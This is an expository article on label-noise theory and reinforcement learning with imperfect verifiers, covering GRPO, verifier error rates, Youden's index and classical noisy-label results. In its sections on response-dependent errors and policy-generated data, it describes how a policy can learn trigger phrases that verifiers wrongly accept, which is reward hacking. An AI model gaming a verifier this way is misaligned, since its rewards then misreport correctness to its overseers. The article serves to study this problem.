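# What label-noise theory says about reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers

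## Reinforcement learning with a verifier that makes mistakes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model writes a response, and a verifier compares it with an answer key or runs it against tests. The response earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training. The method became widely known through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score of a precursor, R1-Zero, on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

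A verifier that compares character strings can reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and a test suite can pass a program with a bug that no test covers. Supervised learning, in which a learner infers a rule from labelled examples, has long had the same problem, because some of the training labels are wrong. Label-noise theory gives conditions under which a learner can still find the right rule. How much of that theory applies to RLVR depends on how closely a mistaken verdict resembles a mistaken label.

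### One prompt through the training loop

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) train models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637. One round of training on this problem has four steps, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (*Rate or Fate?*, 2026) call sampling, scoring, group normalisation and update.

In the sampling step, the policy (the language model being trained) writes several responses to the same prompt. Guo and colleagues drew 16 per question, but this example uses four. In the scoring step, the verifier extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the key. Suppose the verifier accepts any decimal within 0.1% of the key but cannot read fractions. It might then score the four responses as follows.

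| Response | Final answer | True reward r∗ | Verifier reward r̃ | Advantage from r∗ | Advantage from r̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.637 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 79637/1000 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| C | −33.054 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 79.6 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

The true reward r∗ is 1 if the response is correct, and the verifier reward r̃ is the reward the verifier gives. Training uses only r̃. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, points out that r∗ is the reward the designer intends, so what counts as correct depends on the designer's decision. Designers usually intend to reward a right final answer, but one who also cared about valid reasoning would count a lucky guess as wrong.

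The normalisation step turns rewards into advantages. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

With two acceptances among four responses, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so an accepted response has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a rejected one has −1. The update step then changes the policy's parameters θ by

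Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where G is the size of the group, η the learning rate and π(yᵢ | x) the probability that the policy gives to response yᵢ on prompt x. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of parameters makes yᵢ more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy that way, a negative one moves it back. Practical versions also limit the size of each step and usually add a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting far from a reference model.

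In the table, the verifier has swapped the rewards for B and D, so the update makes the correct answer, B, less likely and the wrong answer, D, more likely. The group's average and spread are exactly what a perfect verifier would have produced, so they don't reveal the errors.

Two properties of the advantage matter for any analysis of errors. First, it is relative to the group, so a rare success weighs more than a common one. If the verifier had accepted only A, the average would have been 0.25 and the advantages would have been +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. Second, when all verdicts in a group agree, every response gets an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. RLVR does not depend on GRPO. The Tulu 3 recipe used proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm in which a second network's estimate of the expected reward replaces the group average.

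### Counting the errors

A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Suppose someone grades 100 responses by hand and compares the grades with the verifier's verdicts.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

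The false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, here 12/60 = 0.20. The false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct responses that it rejects, here 6/40 = 0.15. Youden's index is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ = 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65.

J has a direct reading in terms of reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that if the two rates are the same for all responses, the average verifier reward is

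E[r̃ | r∗] = ρ⁺ + J · r∗.

If a correct response earns 0.85 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.20, the difference, J, is 0.65. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts 30% of all responses, whether or not they are correct, has ρ⁺ = 0.30 and ρ⁻ = 0.70, so J = 0 and its verdicts carry no information about correctness. When J is negative, incorrect responses earn more on average than correct ones. According to Rad and colleagues, the sign of J determines whether a policy improves or gets worse.

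The share of rejections that are mistaken is different from ρ⁻, the share of correct responses that are rejected. In the table, 6 of the 54 rejections are mistaken, which is 11%, while ρ⁻ is 15%. Studies sometimes report the share of rejections instead of ρ⁻. For example, Cai and colleagues cite a figure of over 38% for a rule-based mathematics checker, but this is a share of rejections, and one can't calculate ρ⁻ from it without also knowing how many correct responses the checker accepted.

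The hacked share is the fraction of accepted responses that are incorrect, here 12 of 46, or 26%. It depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If a weaker policy gets only 20 of 100 responses right and the verifier's error rates stay the same, the verifier accepts 17 correct responses and 16 incorrect ones. The hacked share rises to 48%, although J is still 0.65.

### Label noise in supervised learning

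Spam filtering illustrates the supervised setting. Each example is an email, described by features such as its words, links and sender. It has a true label, spam or legitimate, and an observed label, the one recorded in the training data. The learner uses the features and observed labels to choose a classifier, a function that predicts a label from the features. The aim is a low risk, which is the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the true labels on new emails. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes the risk from the rate of disagreement with the observed labels, which is all that the learner can measure.

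Theorists classify label noise by what the probability of a wrong label depends on. Under symmetric noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong. For example, a faulty file transfer might flip each label in a spam dataset with a probability of 5%, whether the email is spam or legitimate. Learning requires that this probability stay below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information about which emails are spam.

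Under class-conditional noise, the probability that a label is flipped depends only on the true label. Suppose 20% of spam is labeled "legitimate" because users don't report it, while 1% of legitimate mail is labeled "spam". The noise is class-conditional if every spam message has the same 20% chance of being mislabeled and every legitimate message has the same 1% chance. Diochnos gives the usual condition that the two rates add up to less than 1. For verifiers, this is the condition J > 0. One rate can therefore exceed one half if the other is small enough.

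Under instance-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on the example's features. A fraudulent message that closely imitates a bank's notices is mislabeled more often than a crude one. Diochnos motivates the model with examples near the boundary between two classes, which a human expert finds hard to tell apart, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) names medical image diagnosis as the standard case. Theories of this kind of noise usually still limit the flip probability. In the Massart model, for instance, it may differ between examples but must stay below a fixed bound under one half.

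### From labels to verdicts

In RLVR, the example is a pair of prompt and response, the true label is its correctness r∗, and the observed label is the verifier's verdict r̃. Cai and colleagues treat the verifier as a noisy channel that flips r∗ with probability ρ⁺ or ρ⁻, which is class-conditional noise. They explicitly assume that the two rates do not vary with the prompt or the response, and that, given correctness, a flip is independent of the randomness in sampling the response. They concede that real verifiers break the first assumption, and can partly break the second, when a particular phrase triggers false positives.

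A verifier's errors are random, and so fit the channel, if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the prompt or the response. For example, an overloaded grading server makes random errors if it loses one submission in twenty, regardless of content, and records each lost submission as a fail. Random errors are symmetric noise if the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

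A response-dependent error is caused by some property of the response, called the trigger. If a checker cannot read fractions, the trigger is a final answer written as a fraction, and the checker produces false negatives. If a language model judge approves any response that opens with "Let's solve this problem step by step", the trigger is that opening, and the judge produces false positives. The counterpart in supervised learning is instance-dependent noise, with the response included among the features.

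Verifier errors can also be persistent, meaning that they recur whenever the same prompt or response recurs, rather than being drawn afresh at each visit. A misprint in the answer key is a simple example. If the key for the sum above reads 79.367, the verifier rejects every correct response to that prompt and accepts any response that arrives at 79.367, however often the prompt is repeated. Such repetition is common. In test runs for Tulu 3, training passed over the same 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems about 13 times. Fresh errors tend to average out over 13 visits, but a misprint produces the same wrong feedback each time. A wrong label in a stored dataset is persistent too, but the classical theory assumes that the learner sees many different examples, whose labels are flipped independently.

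These descriptions can overlap. The checker that cannot read fractions makes response-dependent errors, and they are persistent because it returns the same verdict on the same text every time. Egashira and colleagues call any error "systematic" if it is a function of the prompt and the response, which covers both the misprint and the trigger phrase. But a policy may be able to use a trigger phrase on every prompt, while a misprint rewards one wrong answer on one prompt. Gupta and Joshi list wrong reference answers separately from three other sources of error, which are faulty answer extraction, defects in the checker itself, and access that lets the policy tamper with the verifier.

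The correspondence with label noise is incomplete because the policy in RLVR generates its own examples, whereas supervised learning draws them from a fixed source. Each policy update changes the distribution of later examples, so error rates can change even if the verifier doesn't. Suppose a verifier accepts all correct responses and any response that contains a certain phrase. If 1 in 100 incorrect responses contains the phrase at the start of training, ρ⁺ is 0.01 and J is 0.99. If training raises that to 90 in 100, ρ⁺ is 0.90 and J is 0.10. Random errors don't depend on what a response contains, so their rates stay constant throughout training.

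The policy also has a different objective. A classifier must label every email, so learning a pattern of bad labels that covers 1% of the emails lowers its accuracy by at most one percentage point, provided it labels the rest correctly. A policy maximises its average reward over responses it generates. If 1% of its responses are wrong in a way that the verifier always accepts, they get the same reward as correct ones. The policy could therefore produce only responses of that kind and get full reward with no correct answers. Whether it does so depends on how training proceeds from the starting point, not on the reward function alone.

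### Three views of verifier error

Rad and colleagues argue that verifier errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive ("rate, not fate"). Egashira and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on the pattern of errors, because false positives that a policy can learn to trigger may halt or reverse its progress even if they are rare at first. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi find support for a third view, which treats wrong reference answers as a separate kind of noise. On this view, random flips mostly delay learning, while wrong reference answers lower final accuracy, especially when the model itself tends to give those answers.

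The disagreement is largely over empirical questions. One is whether random flips change the final result in actual training runs, and another is whether real verifiers' errors depend only on correctness, as the channel model requires. The others are whether a policy learns the task before it learns the false positives, and whether remedies designed for noisy labels still work when the noise is in the reward.

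## Label noise that does not depend on the features

Under symmetric and class-conditional noise, the rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ describe all the errors. In the spam example, if spam is the positive label, 1, then ρ⁺ is the share of legitimate emails labeled as spam in the training data, and ρ⁻ is the share of spam emails labeled as legitimate.

### From true to noisy probabilities

An email's features do not always determine its true label. Suppose a company sends the same newsletter to many people, and that it is spam for the 40% who never subscribed. Every copy has the same words, links and sender, so a filter can only estimate the probability that a copy is spam. Let η(x) be the probability that an example with features x has true label 1 (this η is unrelated to the learning rate above). For the newsletter, η(x) = 0.4.

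The noisy probability, η̃(x), is the probability that the recorded label is 1. This can happen in two ways. Either the true label is 1 and the noise leaves it alone, which has probability (1 − ρ⁻) · η(x), or the true label is 0 and the noise flips it, which has probability ρ⁺ · (1 − η(x)). Adding the two gives

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ⁻) · η(x) + ρ⁺ · (1 − η(x))
= ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · η(x)
= ρ⁺ + J · η(x).

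*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version, in which the rates may vary with x. It also gives the inverse, η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ⁺)/J, which recovers the true probability from the noisy one if J is not zero. Cai and colleagues' formula for the average verifier reward is the special case in which η(x) is either 0 or 1.

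The classifier with the lowest risk predicts 1 wherever η(x) is above 1/2. But noisy labels, however many there are, only allow a learner to estimate η̃(x). What matters is therefore whether η̃(x) is above 1/2 at the same points. Under symmetric noise at rate ρ, J is 1 − 2ρ, and subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the identity gives

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ) · (η(x) − 1/2).

If ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so every point stays on its own side of the threshold but moves closer to it. With 40% noise, an email that is spam with a probability of 90% has a 58% chance of being labeled spam, and it takes many more examples to tell 58% from 50% than to tell 90% from 50%.

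### How unequal rates move the threshold

Class-conditional noise with J > 0 preserves the ranking of examples, because η̃(x) rises whenever η(x) does. But it moves the threshold. Solving η̃(x) > 1/2 for η(x) gives

η(x) > (1/2 − ρ⁺)/J.

Suppose an automatic labeller marks 30% of legitimate mail as spam and misses 10% of spam. Then ρ⁺ = 0.3, ρ⁻ = 0.1 and J = 0.6, so the right-hand side is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. A learner that applies a threshold of 1/2 to the noisy probability is therefore applying a threshold of 1/3 to the true probability. It classifies the newsletter as spam even though 60% of recipients wanted it, because η̃(x) = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54. More data doesn't help, since 0.54 is the correct value of the noisy probability. The learner has to use a threshold of ρ⁺ + J/2 instead, which is 0.6 here, and to set it the learner needs to know the difference ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

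Symmetric noise has a similar effect if the desired threshold isn't 1/2. Someone who worries about losing real mail might want to delete an email only if its probability of being spam is above 0.9. With 20% symmetric noise, a true probability of 0.9 becomes a noisy probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, so the threshold should move to 0.74. No email has a noisy probability above 0.8, so a filter that kept the threshold at 0.9 would never delete anything. Menon and colleagues prove that 1/2 is the only threshold that this kind of noise leaves unchanged, so robustness to symmetric noise does not extend to performance measures such as the F-score, for which the best threshold is generally not 1/2.

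The threshold shift is harmless if the features determine the label and both noise rates are below one half. In that case η(x) is always 0 or 1, so η̃(x) is ρ⁺ for negative examples and 1 − ρ⁻ for positive ones. The first value is below 1/2 and the second is above it, so cutting at 1/2 still separates the classes perfectly. In the example, the values are 0.3 and 0.9. The condition J > 0 does not guarantee this separation. With ρ⁺ = 0.6 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, J is 0.3, but the two values are 0.6 and 0.9, and a learner that cuts at 1/2 labels everything spam. The ranking is still right, and any cut between 0.6 and 0.9 works. The features determine the label in arithmetic problems like the one above, because the prompt and the response together determine whether the answer is correct.

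### What it means for noise to be harmless

The claim that a learner can tolerate label noise may mean any of three things:

- The best possible classifier, out of all functions of the features, is the same for the noisy labels as for the true ones.
- The best classifier within a restricted class, such as the linear classifiers, is the same.
- Minimising a particular training loss on the noisy labels finds that classifier.

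The discussion so far covers only the best possible classifier. It stays the same under symmetric noise with a rate below one half, and under class-conditional noise if the labels are deterministic and both noise rates are below one half.

For a restricted class, consider how often a classifier disagrees with the noisy labels. Under symmetric noise, a classifier with risk R disagrees with a recorded label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. The rate of disagreement is therefore

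R · (1 − ρ) + (1 − R) · ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · R.

This increases with R, so the noise never changes which of two classifiers is better, and the best classifier in any class, however small, stays the best. For this reason, Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, noise tolerant.

Unequal rates can reverse the order of two classifiers, even with deterministic labels. Suppose ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.1 again, so that legitimate email is mislabelled with probability 0.3 and spam with probability 0.1. Spam filter A's only mistakes are letting through spam that makes up 6% of all email, and filter B's only mistakes are blocking legitimate messages that make up 10%, so A is better. Passing a spam message disagrees with the recorded label with probability 0.9, and flagging it disagrees with probability 0.1, so each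 spam message that A misses adds 0.8 expected disagreements. Each legitimate message that B blocks adds only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A's mistakes therefore add 0.06 × 0.8 = 4.8 percentage points to its rate of disagreement, and B's add 0.10 × 0.4 = 4 points, so B looks better. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) shows that a learner that knows both rates can correct this by reweighting.

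### Learning by counting disagreements

These results concern exact probabilities, but a learner has only a finite sample. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much more data a learner needs when the noise is symmetric. In their example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers, but the searches sometimes miss contraband or find some that another person hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. The official considers N possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest search results.

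By the formula above, the correct rule disagrees with a result at rate ρ, and a rule whose error is greater than ε disagrees at a rate of more than ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · ε. The gap between them is at least s = (1 − 2ρ) · ε, and the sample must be large enough to reveal it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent draws, limits the chance that a rule's observed rate over m examples is off by s/2 in a given direction to exp(−ms²/2). Adding up this chance over all N rules shows that the official picks a rule with error at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

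m ≥ 2 ln(N/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2ρ)²).

With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 5,500 examples are enough at 20% noise, and about 49,500 at 40% noise. Noise at rate ρ multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which grows without limit as ρ approaches one half. The number of rules matters much less because the bound grows only with its logarithm. These figures are upper bounds, and Angluin and Laird cite a later improvement that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

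The official doesn't need to know the noise rate ρ in advance. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate ρ and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the lowest observed rate of disagreement is an estimate of ρ. The result also holds for infinite classes of rules with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels.

Learners can tolerate high noise rates only if the errors are random. Angluin and Laird contrast their model with one in which an adversary chooses the corrupted examples to do the most damage. In the adversarial model, for a wide range of rule classes, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the share of corrupted examples reaches ε. For these classes, 10% malicious noise rules out any guarantee of an error below 10%, while 40% random noise may only increase the amount of data required.

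Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also be computationally hard. Angluin and Laird prove that the problem is NP-complete even when each rule is just a list of features that must all be present, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They still give an efficient method for learning a broader type of rule, a list of requirements that each consist of up to k alternatives, such as "mentions a prize or asks for a password". With n features, there are at most (2n + 1)ᵏ possible requirements but exponentially many lists of them, so the method tests the requirements one by one. If a requirement belongs to the correct rule for spam, every email that fails it is legitimate, and only a share ρ of those emails are labeled "spam". If real spam often fails the requirement, that share is noticeably higher, and the method drops the requirement.

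### Random noise and convex losses

Most practical learners minimise a smoother loss instead of searching for the fewest disagreements. They give each example a score, whose sign is the prediction and whose size is the confidence. Logistic regression, for example, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y · score)), where the label y is +1 or −1. This loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows steadily with the confidence of a wrong one. It is also convex, meaning that its graph curves only upwards, so with a linear score, a learner that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a local minimum.

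Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show that convex losses can fail under symmetric noise in boosting, which combines simple classifiers through a weighted vote. Their theorem covers every convex loss that is differentiable, never increases with y · score, has a negative slope where y · score is zero, and approaches zero as correct predictions become more confident. For any such loss and any noise rate between zero and one half, they construct a data set that some weighted vote classifies perfectly. With the noise added, the vote that minimises the loss gets half of the examples wrong.

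The data set has four examples, all positive, with two features x₁ and x₂. The score is α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, and the learner chooses the weights α₁ and α₂. Three of the examples lie close to the origin, at a distance that Long and Servedio choose to suit the loss and the noise rate. For logistic loss and 10% noise, the values below produce the failure, with the lowest loss at about α₁ = 2.3 and α₂ = 18.8.

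| Example | Copies | (x₁, x₂) | Score at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | (1, 0) | 2.32 |
| "Puller" | 1 | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.96 |
| "Penalizer" | 2 | (0.01, −0.01) | −0.16 |

With α₂ = 0 and any positive α₁, all four scores are positive, so every prediction is right. Without noise, increasing α₁ would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. With noise, the large-margin example is labelled −1 in 10% of cases, and the loss on those cases grows with α₁. This keeps α₁ near 2.3, so if α₂ is zero, the other three examples have scores of only about 0.02 and contribute a lot to the loss. Raising α₂ does not affect the large-margin example, whose x₂ is zero. Each unit of α₂ adds 0.05 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.01 from each penalizer's, which lowers the total loss until α₂ reaches 18.8. By then both penalizers have negative scores, so the learner misclassifies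 them.

The noise here is symmetric, so a perfect linear classifier still has the lowest error rate on the noisy labels, and only the claim about the training loss fails.

Long and Servedio prove that neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights to an amount fixed in advance prevents the failure. They also ran three boosting algorithms on 100 similarly constructed data sets with 10% noise, using simple yes/no classifiers. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whereas a perfect rule would have had an error of 10%, from the wrong labels alone. The data sets were designed to make boosting perform badly, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with natural data.

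Researchers disagree about the cause of the failure. Long and Servedio's title attributes it to convex losses. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the cause is the class of linear classifiers, not the loss or the algorithm. In the example, a learner that could set each score separately would give all four examples the score ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and classify them correctly. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove a general version in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*: if the class contains every possible function, any loss whose minimum gives the best classifier on clean data also gives it under symmetric noise. They also prove that a different convex loss works with linear classifiers. The failure therefore comes from the combination of loss and class, and changing either can fix it, though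 a richer class needs more data.

### Losses that tolerate symmetric noise

Ghosh and colleagues give a simple condition under which a loss tolerates symmetric noise in any class. Let L(s, y) be the loss for score s and label y. The loss is symmetric if L(s, +1) + L(s, −1) equals the same constant K for every score. Flipping a label then changes the loss from L to K − L. If a classifier's average loss on the true labels is R, its average loss on the noisy labels is

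(1 − ρ) · R + ρ · (K − R) = (1 − 2ρ) · R + ρK.

Like the rate of disagreement, this increases with R, so the same classifier minimises both. The 0–1 loss satisfies the condition with K = 1. So does the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(βys)), which is a smooth approximation to the 0–1 loss with steepness set by β. The sigmoid loss on a mislabelled example never exceeds 1, however high its score, whereas the logistic loss has no upper limit. None of the standard convex losses satisfy the condition, and the sigmoid loss is not convex, so training may end in a local minimum. The proof applies to the average over the whole distribution. For a finite sample, Ghosh and colleagues only argue that the result should hold approximately.

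Squared error, (1 − ys)², does not meet this condition, but Manwani and Sastry found that it still tolerates symmetric noise, though no other kind. For linear scores, the best weights are the product of the average of y · x and a matrix that depends only on the features. Flipping labels at rate ρ multiplies the average by 1 − 2ρ and does not change the matrix, so all the scores shrink by the same factor and no prediction changes. The learner does not need to know ρ, as Im and Grigas (2023) point out in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*.

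van Rooyen and colleagues asked whether a loss can be both symmetric and convex. If L(s, +1) is convex and K − L(s, +1) is convex as well, its graph can bend neither up nor down, so it must be a straight line. Apart from scaling and shifting, the only useful candidate is the loss 1 − ys. It resembles the hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − ys), but without the floor at zero, so they call it the unhinged loss. A confident correct prediction earns a large negative loss, which makes up for the large positive loss on a mislabelled example. Some limit on the weights is necessary, because the loss could otherwise fall forever. Within that limit, the best linear weights point in the direction of the average of y · x, and symmetric noise again only rescales this average. On the four examples above, the unhinged loss classifies everything correctly.

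They tested this with a version of Long and Servedio's data, training on 800 noisy examples in each of 125 trials. Training with the hinge loss gave an average error of 15% at 10% noise and 42% at 40% noise. Training with the unhinged loss gave no errors up to 40% noise, but an average error of 34% at 49% noise. In theory, too, noise close to one half remains harmful. The gap between a classifier's average unhinged loss and the best achievable is 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large on true labels as on noisy labels, where ρ is the noise rate. At 40% noise, it is five times as large.

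Strong L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights, can give conventional losses the same robustness. A heavy penalty keeps all scores close to zero, where a smooth convex loss is almost a straight line. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the hinge loss then has exactly the same solution as the unhinged loss, and that the solutions for twice-differentiable convex losses of Long and Servedio's type approach that solution as the penalty grows.

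In RLVR, a policy's average verifier reward is similarly linear in its average true reward. If the verifier's error rates are constant, Cai and colleagues' formula implies that the average verifier reward is J times the average true reward, plus ρ⁺. When J > 0, the policy with the highest average true reward therefore also has the highest average verifier reward. Unequal error rates changed the order of the two spam filters, which were scored on how often their predictions matched the labels. They don't change the order of policies, because a policy's reward depends on how often the verifier accepts its responses.

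A loss can be robust to noise and still produce a poor classifier. A loss that is always zero satisfies the symmetry condition, but it gives the learner nothing to learn from. The unhinged loss can also do badly when no classifier in the class fits the data well. On one of four benchmark data sets that van Rooyen and colleagues report, its test error was 19% even without noise, compared with 5% for the hinge loss. At 20% noise, its error was still 19%, while the hinge loss's error had risen to 21%.

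## Label noise that depends on the features

Labelling errors often cluster. Im and Grigas give the example of a blurred photograph, which annotators mislabel more often than a sharp one. The two error rates then become functions of the features, ρ⁺(x) and ρ⁻(x), and so does J(x) = 1 − ρ⁺(x) − ρ⁻(x). The identity for constant rates still holds at each point separately:

η̃(x) = ρ⁺(x) + J(x) · η(x).

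An error rate that varies with the features doesn't change which classifier is best, as long as the rate at each point is the same for both classes and below one half. This is true even though some emails now have much worse labels than others.

### One rate for both classes

Suppose that an email with features x gets a wrong label with probability ρ(x), whether it is spam or legitimate, and that ρ(x) is below one half everywhere. The equation for symmetric noise then holds at each point, with ρ(x) in place of ρ:

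η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (η(x) − 1/2).

The factor 1 − 2ρ(x) differs between emails but is always positive, so η̃(x) is above 1/2 exactly where η(x) is. The best classifier decides each email separately, so it classifies every email as it would with true labels.

Menon and colleagues extend this to classifiers that are not optimal. Their result concerns the regret, which is the amount by which a classifier's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk. Passing an email that is spam with a probability of 90% means being wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, so the mistake costs 0.8. In general, a mistake at x costs |2η(x) − 1|. Measured on the noisy labels, the same mistake costs only (1 − 2ρ(x)) times as much. If ρ(x) never exceeds some ρmax below one half, averaging over all emails gives

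true regret ≤ noisy regret / (1 − 2ρmax).

With ρmax = 0.4, a classifier that comes within one percentage point of the best possible result on noisy labels is within five points of the best possible result on true labels. Any algorithm that is consistent for the noisy labels, meaning that its regret goes to zero as the data grow, is therefore also consistent for the true ones. The learner doesn't need to know ρ(x), or even where the errors are concentrated. The factor of five is pessimistic if heavy noise affects only a few emails. Menon and colleagues prove a second bound that depends partly on the average of 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)) instead of its maximum.

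Some standard methods are not consistent for the noisy labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian, but after label noise each labelled class is a mixture of two Gaussians. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated two Gaussian classes, one of which made up 90% of the data, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. The best possible error was 7.0%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines performed well despite the noise, particularly on large samples, while the error of discriminant analysis stayed clearly above 7.0% however large the sample.

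### Thresholds, rankings and restricted classes

As with symmetric noise, the guarantee covers only the threshold of 1/2. Menon and colleagues show that η(x) > t is equivalent to η̃(x) > t + ρ(x) · (1 − 2t). For a true threshold of 0.9, the threshold on η̃(x) must be 0.9 where the labels are clean and 0.58 where 40% of them are wrong. A single adjusted threshold is no longer enough, so the learner would have to know ρ(x) at every point.

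Feature-dependent noise can also scramble rankings. Take an email with η(x) = 0.9 from a region with 40% noise, and another with η(x) = 0.7 from a region without noise. Their noisy probabilities are 0.58 and 0.7. Both remain on the spam side of 1/2, but a learner that ranks emails by suspicion now puts them in the wrong order. A common measure of ranking quality is the AUC (the area under a curve that plots true against false positive rates), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Menon and colleagues prove that a ranking with nearly the best AUC on noisy labels also has nearly the best AUC on true labels if J(x) is positive everywhere and three conditions hold:

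- Both error rates depend on x only through a score that ranks the examples in the same order as η(x).
- Neither rate falls as η(x) moves towards 1/2 from either side.
- The difference ρ⁻(x) − ρ⁺(x) never increases as the score rises.

The first two conditions describe annotators who err most on borderline cases. The third always holds if the two rates are equal or constant, but it fails if, for example, annotators mislabel half of the legitimate emails wherever η(x) is at most 1/2 and make no other errors. An email with η(x) = 0.4 then has a noisy probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, while one with η(x) = 0.6 stays at 0.6, so the less suspicious email ranks higher. When all the conditions hold, the true shortfall in AUC is at most the noisy shortfall multiplied by π̃(1 − π̃)/(π(1 − π) · Jmin), where π and π̃ are the true and noisy shares of positive examples and Jmin is the lowest value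 of J(x).

Menon and colleagues also tested noise near the boundary on images of handwritten 6s and 7s. They discarded the images that a linear classifier could not separate with a clear margin, and flipped training labels more often for images closer to the boundary. Ridge regression, which minimises squared error with a penalty on large weights, classified 98.7% of test images correctly when 16% of the training labels were wrong, and 94.5% when 30% were wrong. When 45% were wrong, its accuracy fell to 69%, while an algorithm called the Isotron reached 81%. The Isotron learns a linear score together with an increasing curve that turns scores into probabilities, and it needs no information about the noise rates.

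If the learner must choose from a restricted class, noise can change which classifier in that class looks best. Suppose the features determine the true label. A mistake at x then adds 1 − 2ρ(x) expected disagreements with the noisy labels, so mistakes add fewer disagreements where there is more noise. A filter that misclassifies 6% of all mail, all in a region with clean labels, adds 6 percentage points to its rate of disagreement. Another filter misclassifies 10% of all mail, all in a region with 30% noise, which adds only 0.10 × 0.4 = 4 points, so it looks better although it is worse. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the classifier that looks best has at most 1/(1 − 2ρmax) times the risk of the one that is best. In the example, this allows a risk of up to 15%. If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes, the bound is zero, and the noise is harmless even for a small class.

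### When the rate also depends on the label

If the two rates differ at x, the identity can be rearranged into

2η̃(x) − 1 = J(x) · (2η(x) − 1) + ρ⁺(x) − ρ⁻(x).

The left-hand side is positive where the noisy label is more likely to be spam than not. If J(x) is positive, the first term on the right has the same sign as 2η(x) − 1, so it favours the correct decision. The difference ρ⁺(x) − ρ⁻(x) can have the opposite sign, and the best decision changes if the difference is large enough. Cannings and colleagues prove that, when J(x) is positive, the best decision at x stays the same if the more likely class's error rate exceeds the other's by less than J(x) · |2η(x) − 1|. With ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, the newsletter that 40% of recipients consider spam doesn't meet this condition, because the difference is 0.2 and the limit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With the same error rates, an email that has only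 a 10% probability of being spam does meet it, because its limit is 0.48.

When the features determine the label, only one of the two rates matters at each point. The noise leaves the best decision unchanged for a legitimate email if ρ⁺(x) is below one half, and for a spam email if ρ⁻(x) is below one half. As with constant rates, a positive J(x) does not ensure this.

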